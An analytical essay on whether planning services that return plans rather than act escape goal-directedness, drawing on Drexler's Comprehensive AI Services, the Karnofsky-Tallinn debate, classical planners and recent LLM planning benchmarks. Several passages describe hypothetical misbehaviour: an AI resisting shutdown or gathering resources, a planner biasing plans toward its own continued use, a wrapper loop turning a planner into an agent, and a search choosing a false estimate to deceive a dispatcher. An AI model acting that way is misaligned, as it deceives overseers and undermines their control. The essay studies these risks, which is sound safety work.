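# Whether AI planning services that output plans instead of actions escape goal-directedness

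## What a planning service is and what it would mean for it to have goals

A planning service is a computer system that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns a plan, but does not carry it out. With a route finder, for example, the driver enters a destination, the program returns a list of turns, and the driver may follow them, change them or ignore them. The requester is the person or organisation that supplies the goal and asks for the plan.

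In mathematical terms a planning service is a function of two inputs:

plan = f(goal, situation)

This definition covers the system's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. The system might look up a stored answer, imitate what experts did in similar cases, or search through thousands of candidate plans and predict the results of each.

Whereas a planning service only outputs plans, an agent chooses actions, carries them out, observes the results and chooses again, in pursuit of a goal. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns agents. A very capable agent with a badly chosen goal might gather money and access, or resist its operators' attempts to switch it off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Researchers disagree about whether a planning service could supply the same intelligence without pursuing a goal, which would give people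 the benefit with less of that danger.

In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) conceded that nobody has a sharp definition of "agent". His working definition is that a system is an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some kind of planning and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars are agents by this definition.

### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest statement of the idea of AI as a set of services. His framework, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from the way companies already build and sell AI, as systems that translate text, recognise faces or steer cars. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services are normally bounded, meaning that each does its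 task in limited time with limited resources. Drexler calls them "comprehensive" because he expects them eventually to cover nearly every task people want done, including developing new services. When no system exists for a new task, development services build one, whereas other writers would have a single general-purpose mind take on the task.

In this picture, agents are one class of product among many. Some clients will want a system that acts in the world, and developers will supply it. But the services as a whole are no more an agent than a machine shop is, and many of the most capable ones need not be agents either. Drexler's standard example is translation. A translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives and still be a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. He extends the claim to planning, based on how planning work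 divides into smaller tasks.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

In 2012, seven years before that report, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between working out an answer and acting on it within a single program. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with making future AI safe. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

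His two kinds of system begin with the same step. Given an existing data set D, each calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P:

A = the action a for which P(predicted outcome of a, given D) is highest

What happens next makes the difference.

- A tool summarises the calculation for its user: what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also give high values of P.
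- An agent executes A.

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can make it either act on the result or display it. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, spoke its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with a score beside each.

Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky infers that the program has no reason to trick anybody. His wording is a little loose when he writes that Google Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximize, because his own description of a tool begins with a search for the action that maximizes a parameter P. The two statements are consistent if finding the action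 that would make P high is different from making P high. A tool is instructed only to find the action. Google Maps finishes when it displays the best route, and whether anyone drives that route doesn't affect the calculation.

Some people had objected to Karnofsky that a tool must collect information to score its options well, and that collecting information is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed, apart perhaps from a few simple lookups that its programmers have approved in advance. If more data would help, the tool reports this and suggests how somebody might get it.

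All of this assumes that considering and scoring actions can be separated from executing them. Karnofsky could cite nearly every program he knew as evidence that this is true of existing software. He had an intuition that it is also true of intelligence in general, but said he was not highly confident of it. The separation clearly holds for route finders. It holds less well for a system that learns what it needs to know by acting, because its calculations and actions continually inform each other.

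### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out most of this a year earlier, in an argument with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought more highly of the Singularity Institute than Karnofsky did. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of their call and the emails that followed through May and June.

In those emails Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The program first turns the user's request into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. For each action on a fixed list, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data and scores the prediction. It then reports the highest-scoring action through an interface that breaks the action into parts and shows what would probably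 happen at different times. The user can add constraints and run it again. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

Tallinn worried first about the prediction function, which he compared to a rug that hides all the potential problems. He argued that a predictor good enough to foresee the effects of any action would be extremely powerful, and asked what guaranteed that its calculations would have no side effects, such as commandeering more hardware to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky answered that any program that compares actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do, and that he could not see how evaluating a formula would interfere with the world.

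Tallinn also considered that somebody could connect the planner to a trivial "master" program, a loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries out each reply. His example was a program that keeps requesting the best data packets to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such a program would probably, though not definitely, be easy to build, but doubted that sensible people would want to build it. He was more afraid of the planner's user, and wrote that a Google Maps AGI would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

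By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had narrowed their dispute to one scenario, in which the first AGI is of the Google Maps kind, it has no side effects, and nobody uses it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn gave this less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent. He thought Karnofsky would put it above 99 per cent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Neither had data to support his estimate. Of the three conditions, only the absence of side effects concerns how the planner itself works. The others depend on which designs developers try first and on what people do with the one that succeeds. Karnofsky attributed the disagreement more to philosophy and guesses about human behaviour than to computer science.

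### Oracles

An oracle is a system that answers questions. Karnofsky brought up the term in his call with Tallinn to describe a computer that reports what different actions would lead to but does not act on the result. In a later email, Tallinn cited a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing. It distinguishes oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. In 2011 Karnofsky was willing to call his proposal a form of oracle.

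By 2012 Karnofsky had changed his mind. The discussions of oracles he had seen described two kinds. One is a hostile AI that people confine and hope to control by force. The other has a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, and writing that function is likely to be as hard as building a benevolent agent. In both cases, the oracle's own utility function drives its behaviour. Karnofsky's tool has no utility function, so it doesn't need to be confined or made benevolent.

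A commenter on Armstrong (2012), *Tools versus agents*, a critical reply to Karnofsky, drew the contrast between oracles and tools more exactly. On this account, an oracle has a lasting interest in something like answering questions well in general, which could give it a motive to interfere with matters outside the question at hand. A tool receives P along with the request and reports which plans score highest on it. The commenter was not sure that the distinction would hold up under closer analysis, and others rejected it from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, classed the tool as a kind of planning oracle in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012).

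Karnofsky's tool is a planning service, and so is an oracle with a lasting utility function when someone asks it for a plan. A requester could not tell the two apart by the form of their output. Calling a system a planning service therefore doesn't establish whether it has goals, and anyone who says that it has none needs to explain what having goals would involve.

### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

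The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asks how, at the level of the machine, a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. The question is hard to answer all at once because calling a system "goal-directed" can mean any of three things.

"Goal-directed" can describe a computation: a procedure that selects its output by how well the predicted results meet a goal it was given. Google Maps fits this definition, and so does every tool in Karnofsky's sense. We can test whether a procedure is goal-directed by changing the goal, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the procedure selects a different output.

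Having goals can also mean that the system has preferences of its own, in the sense that it keeps the same ranking of world states across requests and acts to bring about the states it ranks higher. A planning service can act only by choosing what to put in the plan, so such preferences would bias its answers to unrelated requests in the same direction. The ranking has to play a part in selecting the output. An observer's ability to describe the system as if it had a ranking is not enough, because, as Karnofsky remarks, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. Drexler makes the same point with a system that takes no actions, whose behaviour is consistent with any preferences.

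The phrase can also describe the whole deployed system: the planner, the people who read its plans, the machines that carry them out and any feedback that comes back. This system steers towards an outcome if it pushes the world in that direction and corrects itself when conditions change. A driver and a route finder form such a system when the driver asks for a new route after every wrong turn, and together they will tend to reach the airport. Tallinn's master program would steer in the same way without a driver.

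The claim about computation can be true of a system even when the other two are false. An example is Karnofsky's loop, written out in full as a program with a short list of routes and a fixed map. If a user requests the fastest drive to the airport and then the slowest, the program returns opposite answers, because it picks the route that scores best on the goal supplied with each request. The code contains no other score and keeps nothing between runs, so it has no ranking of its own. If the user then closes the window, the program does nothing to make the drive happen.

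This proves that the combination is possible, but not that every planning service has it. The argument relied on reading the code and seeing that there was only one score. An empty memory would not have been enough, because a fixed function can be biased the same way on every call, just as a badly adjusted scale reads too high for every customer. If developers had trained a planner on examples instead of writing its search procedure themselves, they could not rule out such a bias just because the planner takes in a request and outputs a plan.

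Armstrong suggests that an AI's plans could favour particular future uses of the AI even if it had no preferences, simply because a plan often works better if a very capable system oversees it. A requester who noticed this pattern would have to work out whether it came from the planner's own preferences or from the requirements of the requested goal.

### The hospital's request

Suppose patients in a hospital's emergency department wait 240 minutes on average, and the managers ask a planning service how to cut this to 120 minutes within a year. The hospital is the requester, and the goal is to reach the lower average by the deadline. The description of the situation might include arrivals by hour, staff rosters, the number of beds and the budget. The service might propose a separate stream for minor injuries, earlier discharges from the wards so that beds are free by noon, and two more nurses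 on the evening shift.

If the claim is that a supplied goal organises the computation, the managers need to know what the service scored. Sending ambulances to other hospitals could lower the average wait, just as treating people faster would. So the managers also need to know whether anything in the request, the list of permitted actions or the scoring rules out a plan that meets the target in a way nobody at the hospital intended.

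Whether the service has preferences of its own depends on whether its plan advances anything the hospital did not ask for. Suppose two plans would both bring the wait to 120 minutes at the same cost, but one has the managers consult the service every week. A service that scored plans only on predicted wait and cost would score the two equally. If it still favoured the plan with weekly consultations, and did the same when planning a school timetable or a delivery schedule, people would have reason to suspect that it had a preference of its own.

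The claim about the deployed whole raises the question of what pushes the wait towards 120 minutes after the service has delivered its plan, and who can stop it. The managers might reject half the plan and try the rest for a month. Or they might connect the service to the software that assigns staff and beds, feed it the latest waiting times each night, and let its revised plan take effect by morning. The planner could be the same program in both cases.

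## How classical planning programs search, and what keeps them harmless

Computer scientists have been writing planning programs for more than fifty years. The best understood are classical planners, which search through possible sequences of actions until they find one that leads to a goal. The requester's goal determines which plan the program produces, so a classical planner performs goal-directed computation. Yet few people worry that a program for scheduling lorries or lifts will try to gain power. Whether a far more capable planning service would warrant as little worry depends on what makes the existing programs harmless.

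### States, actions and goals

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and most later planning languages build on its way of stating a problem. The program represents the world as a set of facts, such as the locations of the robot and a box. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. The program treats all other facts as unchanged. An earlier system needed explicit rules stating, for instance, that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every step.

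Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the rule in set notation. If a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, then

new state = (s without the facts in Delete(a)), together with the facts in Add(a)

If a precondition is missing, the action isn't available. A plan is a sequence of available actions that begins in the initial state and ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

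Nilsson and Fikes separated planning from acting. Applying an action during planning changes only the program's description of the world, and a separate routine moves the robot. The planner can simulate pushing the box thousands of times without the box moving. Four decades later, Karnofsky's tool relies on the same separation.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and his colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL problem has a domain file, which defines the actions and the kinds of facts, and a task file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

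Suppose a truck is at A, a package is at B, and the package has to reach C. Roads connect every pair of places. The domain file needs three actions:

- Drive from x to y. The truck must be at x. Afterwards it is at y and no longer at x.
- Load at x. The truck and the package must both be at x. Afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer at x.
- Unload at x. The truck must be at x with the package inside. Afterwards the package is at x and no longer in the truck.

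The shortest plan is to drive to B, load, drive to C and unload. This problem has only twelve states, because the truck can be in three places and the package can be in any of those places or in the truck.

### Searching with a heuristic

A planner that searches forward starts from the initial state, finds the available actions and computes the state that each would produce. It then repeats this from the new states. Nilsson and Fikes expected a robot to have too many available actions for such a simple method, so they designed STRIPS to look for actions that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. Many later planners search forward, but with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains.

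Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the best-known algorithm of this kind, A* (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. It gives every state a score:

f = g + h

A* always continues from the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of the actions so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

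One way to calculate h is to solve an easier problem in which actions have no delete lists. A truck that drives from A to B then counts as being in both places. If every action in the delivery problem costs 1, the search begins like this:

| Actions so far | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Drive to B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Drive to C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Drive to B, load | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Drive to C, drive to B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

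Driving to C first looks as good as driving to B, because the heuristic treats the truck as still being at C after it goes back for the package. One step later, f rises to reflect the mistake. The program has also reached the same state in fewer steps, so it drops the detour and continues from the state where the truck is loaded at B.

These estimates can be very good. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) used three sets of small problems to test a heuristic that ignores delete lists. The heuristic's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, compared with 0.40 for a neural network the researchers had built for the purpose.

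Larger problems need this guidance. With 3 trucks, 20 places and 10 packages, each truck has 20 possible positions and each package has 23, since it can be at any place or in any truck. The number of states is

20³ × 23¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

A computer that examined a billion states per second would take about ten years to examine every state. Modern planners avoid examining most of them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports tests in which a classical planner called LAMA, given 30 minutes per problem, found a 1,438-step plan for moving passengers by lift.

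### Why these programs have caused no fear of takeover

Classical planners differ from the systems people worry about in several ways. To see which difference matters, we can remove one feature from the delivery planner and ask whether the planner would become dangerous. We can also keep the feature, imagine a far more capable planner, and ask whether the feature would still protect anyone.

Limited power is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the delivery planner could instantly find the optimal plan for any number of trucks, its plans would still consist of driving, loading and unloading. Limited power may protect against a planner with wider scope, but only until that planner becomes more powerful.

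The goal also lapses when a classical planner returns its plan. The delivery company could change this by storing the goal and rerunning the program every minute. The program would then keep producing plans to get the package to C indefinitely, but the plans would be just as harmless as before. Developers can also make a more capable planner's goals lapse by clearing its memory between requests. This prevents one request's goal from carrying over into the next, but it doesn't limit what a single plan contains, and a single goal can cover a long period, such as keeping a hospital's waiting times low for ten years.

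The fixed list of actions does more to keep a classical planner harmless. The delivery planner can't propose bribing a customs officer, however well it searches, because bribery is not on the list. How much protection the list gives depends on how much each action can do. Tallinn's imagined program could choose only which data packets to send over the internet, but it might have done almost anything by sending them. A warehouse planner could keep a narrow list however capable it became, but a service that advises on every kind of problem could not, because requesters would want it to suggest actions that nobody had thought of.

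People also write the planner's model of the world. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that the same people have usually written the goal, so it fits the model. It specifies exactly the parts of the modelled world that somebody wants to change. When a program learns its model from data, the requester may not know which facts the model contains or what its labels refer to. For the delivery planner, this would probably only mean more bad routes, as long as the list of actions stayed the same. But no team could write down everything that matters in running a hospital, so a far more capable planner would almost certainly have a learned model.

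The planner's harmlessness seems to depend more on what the model leaves out than on who wrote it. The facts in the delivery problem describe a truck and a package, but not whether the dispatcher believes an estimate or whether the computer running the planner is switched on. The search therefore can't choose a plan for its effect on the dispatcher. It also can't arrive at an instrumental subgoal, meaning something useful for many different goals, such as money, access or staying in operation.

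A programmer could change this without touching the search. Suppose she adds the fact "the dispatcher approves" and makes it a precondition of driving. She also adds two actions that produce approval, preparing an honest estimate at a cost of 3 and sending a false one at a cost of 1. A* will now return a plan that begins with the false estimate, because that plan has a lower total cost. She had to expand both the model and the list of actions to get this result, because without the new fact a false estimate would not help reach the goal, and without the new action no plan could include one.

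A route planner will never need a description of its users, but the hospital's planner has to predict how nurses and managers will respond to a new rota, and the managers also read the plan. Designers could try to leave out the managers' reactions to the plan itself, but that would be hard with a model trained on a large body of text, which includes a great deal about people taking advice and about AI systems.

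The delivery planner is harmless mainly because its actions and its model are narrow, and a general planning service would have to relax both limits. The good record of classical planners is strong evidence that goal-directed computation can be powerful and safe within a narrow field, but weak evidence about planners that work outside one. It also does not settle whether a system that searches well enough for an outcome must in some sense prefer it.

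### Valid plans that do harm

A plan can also do damage that a narrow model leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that must cross a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. The goal requires only that the truck be at the factory, so driving straight there is a valid plan. But that plan cuts off a beaver and a raccoon from all three places they might want to reach. If the truck stops to clean some squares along the way, it blocks only one of the three.

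The model in this example includes oil, so a planner can compare the two plans if somebody tells it to count the blocked places. If the model had no fact for oil, cleaning would only add steps to the plan, so the planner would send the truck straight to the factory.

Telling the planner to change as little as possible doesn't solve the problem. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change that the goal did not prescribe. By that definition the delivery plan has three harmless side effects: the truck is no longer at A, the truck is at C, and the package is no longer at B. A planner that minimised side effects would add a drive back to A, so the only side effect left would be that the package is no longer at B. Suppose the package contains vaccine, the truck has no refrigeration, and the model doesn't include temperature. The planner would still return a valid plan with one side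 effect, and the clinic at C would receive spoiled vaccine.

Designers can forbid particular dangers. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents planners that accept a condition which must stay false throughout the plan. But someone has to think of the condition first, and the model has to be able to express it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that any model of a complex real setting will be incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

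Klassen, McIlraith and Muise see some hope in learned models with large vocabularies. Such a model might include facts about oil or temperature even if the requester never mentioned them, and a planner could then check its plans for damage. But a model rich enough to predict most of the harm will also describe people, money and computers. Using one would reduce accidental damage but remove part of what keeps the delivery planner from proposing deception.

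### Language models that write plans directly

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. A requester can get a plan from an LLM in ordinary language or in PDDL, without a separate search program.

Until recently, language models produced poor plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without error and reached the goal. They also tested six models on Blocksworld, a standard problem about restacking blocks, with misleading names for the actions and objects, and none solved more than 4.3 per cent of the problems. They concluded that the models were probably recalling approximate plans rather than working them out.

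Corrêa and colleagues have since found very different results. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each language model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, without tools. The researchers used VAL, a program that checks a plan step by step against the PDDL files, to determine whether each plan worked. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names.

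| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, overall, though not in every domain. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do.

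The results with random names are relevant to safeguards as well as ability. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because it has no information about trucks beyond what is in the files. Every language model that solved any problems did worse after the renaming, so the meanings of the words must have contributed to its plans. Debnath and colleagues isolated this effect by gradually renaming the facts in Blocksworld while keeping the structure of each problem the same, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure alone. That explains only part of its score, because it still did well in four domains that it never identified.

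A language model that writes plans directly therefore draws on background knowledge that nobody wrote down for it, including knowledge of people and computers. It can also propose any action that language can describe. In the tests, VAL rejected every step that was not in the PDDL files, but a manager who asks for a plan to shorten waiting times has no such files. Of the delivery planner's distinguishing features, the easiest for developers to keep is that its goal lapses after each request.

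They may also lose the useful answer that no plan exists. A classical planner can prove this by searching every reachable state. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks written in ordinary English and checked the answers against hidden PDDL files. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the models identified them as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. The researchers deliberately chose four older models without training in long reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

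In the same experiment, the models tested did not need to work as agents to plan well. In one condition a model wrote a complete plan, and in the other it worked as an agent that could inspect the state before each action. The best plan-writing system solved 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks, while the best agent solved 40 per cent. The agents could have written a full plan first and then followed it, so the environment does not explain the gap. They inspected the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most of their failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold.

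### Language models that write the problem for a classical solver

Developers can instead have a language model turn a request into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. The planner guarantees that its plan is valid for the files it received. *TESS* (2026) reviews these methods and finds that most still handle only small classical problems and struggle with many objects.

How much of the planning problem people delegate depends on which files the language model writes. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) prompts the language model to write both the domain file, which contains the actions, and the problem file, which contains the goal. If the plan fails, the language model rewrites both files and the search resumes from the failed step. People no longer write the list of actions, the model of the world or the formal goal, and all three can change during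 the work.

They can still read the files before anyone uses the plan, which is an advantage over a language model that works everything out internally. But they have to notice what is missing. If the language model leaves out the patient's consent as a precondition for a transfer between hospitals, the solver can return a plan that meets every listed condition and still moves the patient without consent. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn that people who give their goals in ordinary language are especially likely to expect the system to fill in common sense.

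A more cautious approach has people specify the actions and the goal, and uses the language model only to improve the search. In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises programs that produce plans. On 240 problems in eight domains, where a score of 1 meant matching the cost of the reference plan, the programs averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit. *LeanPlan* (2026) has language models write heuristics together with proofs that they never overestimate the remaining cost. A bad heuristic can make A* slow or, if it overestimates, lead it to a suboptimal plan, but it can't add to the actions people specified.

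### Generating plans and checking them

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and other programs, called critics, check them. Some critics test whether a plan is correct, for example by running VAL or a simulation. Others assess matters such as style or the user's preferences, and these can be language models too. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again until every correctness critic accepts the plan. People help to set up a model of each domain and to clarify each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the repeated guessing because it would take too much of their time and because they can steer the language model towards the right answer without realising it.

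With VAL as the critic, language models solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 per cent of problems in a logistics domain, but only about 10 per cent of Blocksworld problems with misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the method on a travel-planning test where the best existing approach with GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed 0.7 per cent of the time. Their system did about six times as well as the baselines within ten rounds. The models are now several generations old, so these results are better evidence that checking helps than of how well the method would work today.

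The checking has to come from outside the language model. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their agents a critic that was another copy of the same model, the share of attempts on solvable tasks that ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold fell only from 67 to 66 per cent. They recommend an independent validator that stops such actions before the agent carries them out.

An external critic can restore the fixed list of actions if people write the list. Kambhampati and colleagues would let language models draft the models that critics use, and have experts review the drafts. In the travel test, a language model also suggested which kinds of critic were needed, under light human supervision. The more of this work people delegate to language models, the more the check depends on the same kind of system that wrote the plan.

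A* picks among valid plans by cost, which anyone can recompute. In LLM-Modulo, even well-written critics might all accept many different plans, and the requester gets whichever of these the language model proposed first. If the language model always proposed the hospital plan with weekly consultations first, VAL would accept it every time, provided that consultations were on the list of permitted actions.

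## Drexler's argument that planning services need no goals of their own

Classical planners are harmless mainly because people give them a short list of actions and a narrow model of the world. Drexler expects strong demand for planners without either limit, which would understand the outside world, work out ways to change it and discuss them with customers. He admits that such a system fits the standard description of a dangerous AI, but argues that it could still be safe because of the kind of task people set and the way developers build and select its parts.

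### Tasks that come to an end

The argument starts from two theses in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which final goals it could have. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

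Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small goal that is soon finished, such as translating one sentence. Acquiring money or preventing next month's shutdown would not help with the translation, so a system that tried to do either would waste effort. Drexler also points out that Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence assumes final goals that concern the future.

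A goal with a narrow subject can still be unbounded, however. Drexler credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a program told to play the best possible game of chess, which might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery, because "best possible" puts no limit on how much it may use. A program that has to choose a move within two minutes on one computer has no use for more machinery. A bounded task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as on subject. Drexler thinks practical tasks nearly always have them, because customers want work finished without undue cost or delay. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of a series of essays, adds that doing such a task well means using fewer resources.

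The hospital's planning service might have one hour to write a plan for the coming year. In his essay *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler remarks that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. This seems right, since the service doesn't need to be running next year to finish its work today. But the plan's goal is still in the future, and more money, staff or access to records would help the hospital reach it. A service searching for good plans can therefore find and recommend the usual instrumental subgoals. The argument from bounded tasks is a good reason to expect that the planner won't seek these things for itself, but a much weaker reason to expect that its plans won't include them.

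Drexler also expects the AI economy as a whole to tend towards the same subgoals, because useful software stays in use and popular services earn money that pays for more computers. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. An economy can accumulate resources without having a will, and he thinks the same would be true of a large collection of AI services.

### Inside a design service

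Drexler develops the argument in most detail for engineering design. He treats design as a kind of planning because it uses limited materials, time and money to reach an end. He divides an AI design service into levels, which the hospital's request could also pass through.

At the top, a conversational interface translates between what the customer says and an informal description of what the customer wants. It can also handle sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs. If the hospital's managers complained that patients wait too long, the interface would ask whether they mean the wait for a doctor or the length of the whole visit.

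The next level turns the informal description into a formal specification and refines it with the customer. For the hospital, the specification might require an average wait of 120 minutes or less within a year, no budget increase beyond a stated sum, and no ambulances sent elsewhere. If the managers forget about ambulances, somebody should notice at this level.

The core of the service repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the customer's objectives and constraints, including general constraints that nobody thought to state. A shared library keeps successful designs in a reusable form, so one hospital's layout for treating minor injuries could become the starting point for another's.

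Before anybody deploys a design, people screen it with help from AI and compare it with competing designs. Experience with the deployed designs then informs later work. AI systems outside the service develop and upgrade all these components.

The core is a clear case of goal-directed computation:

score(plan) = how well the plan's predicted results meet the objectives and constraints

Karnofsky's tool begins with the same step. If the managers change the objective, a different plan gets the highest score. So Drexler's architecture includes a search that scores plans by their outcomes, and his claim that the service is not an agent has to be compatible with this.

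Drexler bases his argument on the premise that no component has the task of optimizing its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world". Whether this is true depends on what "optimizing" means. The hospital's plans are scored by how many people would be waiting in the building next year, which is a state of the world. If ranking such states and picking the plan with the best one counts as optimizing, the premise is false, because the core does this. If optimizing means acting until the world reaches a highly ranked state, the premise holds, because the core stops once it has found a plan with a good score, even if the managers never use it.

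Drexler would also avoid reducing everything to one score where people's preferences are unclear. The service could instead apply the Pareto criterion, which discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose the core finds three plans:

| Plan | Average wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 minutes | £2 million |
| B | 140 minutes | £1 million |
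| C | 150 minutes | £1.5 million |

The service drops C because B is both faster and cheaper. It offers A and B, and the managers decide whether 20 minutes is worth £1 million. The core still selects plans by their predicted results, but the managers make the judgement that people would disagree about most.

Drexler argues that a single general agent asked for a design would still have to understand the request, write a specification, and generate and test candidates. In his words, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Human engineers divide design work in much the same way. Drexler expects real systems to divide it further, because designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft's structure.

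### Selection against wasted effort

Drexler thinks components are unlikely to acquire goals by accident because of how developers select them. AI systems for basic research produce algorithms and other tools, which AI systems for development use to build services. At both stages, selection favours components that perform well. A component that uses computing power on something other than its task will be slower or more expensive than a rival, so selection will tend to remove it. Drexler expects this pressure to discourage irrelevant modelling and planning as well as irrelevant actions, so more optimization would make a component stick more closely to its task.

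This argument is reasonable for distractions that reduce performance. A planner that spent half its time working out how to avoid replacement would do worse than one that spent all its time on the hospital. But some preferences don't affect performance. A planner that always favoured the hospital plan with weekly consultations could do just as well on waiting time and cost, so selection for performance would not tend to remove that preference.

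Selection pressure can even favour such a preference. If managers who consult the service every week also rate it more highly, a developer who selects for high ratings will select for the weekly meetings. Drexler recognises the general problem and warns that competition for customers can produce systems that are harmful but appealing. He compares them with news that spreads regardless of truth and foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. His selection argument is therefore only as good as the measure of performance that developers use. Selection makes elaborate scheming less likely, but a bias could survive if it barely lowers measured performance or if users like it.

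### Who makes the decisions

If AI systems plan better than people, competition might push people to let the systems make the decisions too. Drexler concedes this for what he calls tactical actions, where speed is critical. Computers already react faster than people when they control vehicles or launch defensive missiles. A trading firm that waited for a person to approve every trade would lose money to its rivals.

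Drexler thinks strategic decisions are different. A strategy guides action over a long period, so taking a few days to think does little harm. Mistakes are more serious, and people may not agree on what would count as success. Above all, a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader who chooses among them gets most of the benefit of the system's intelligence and keeps control.

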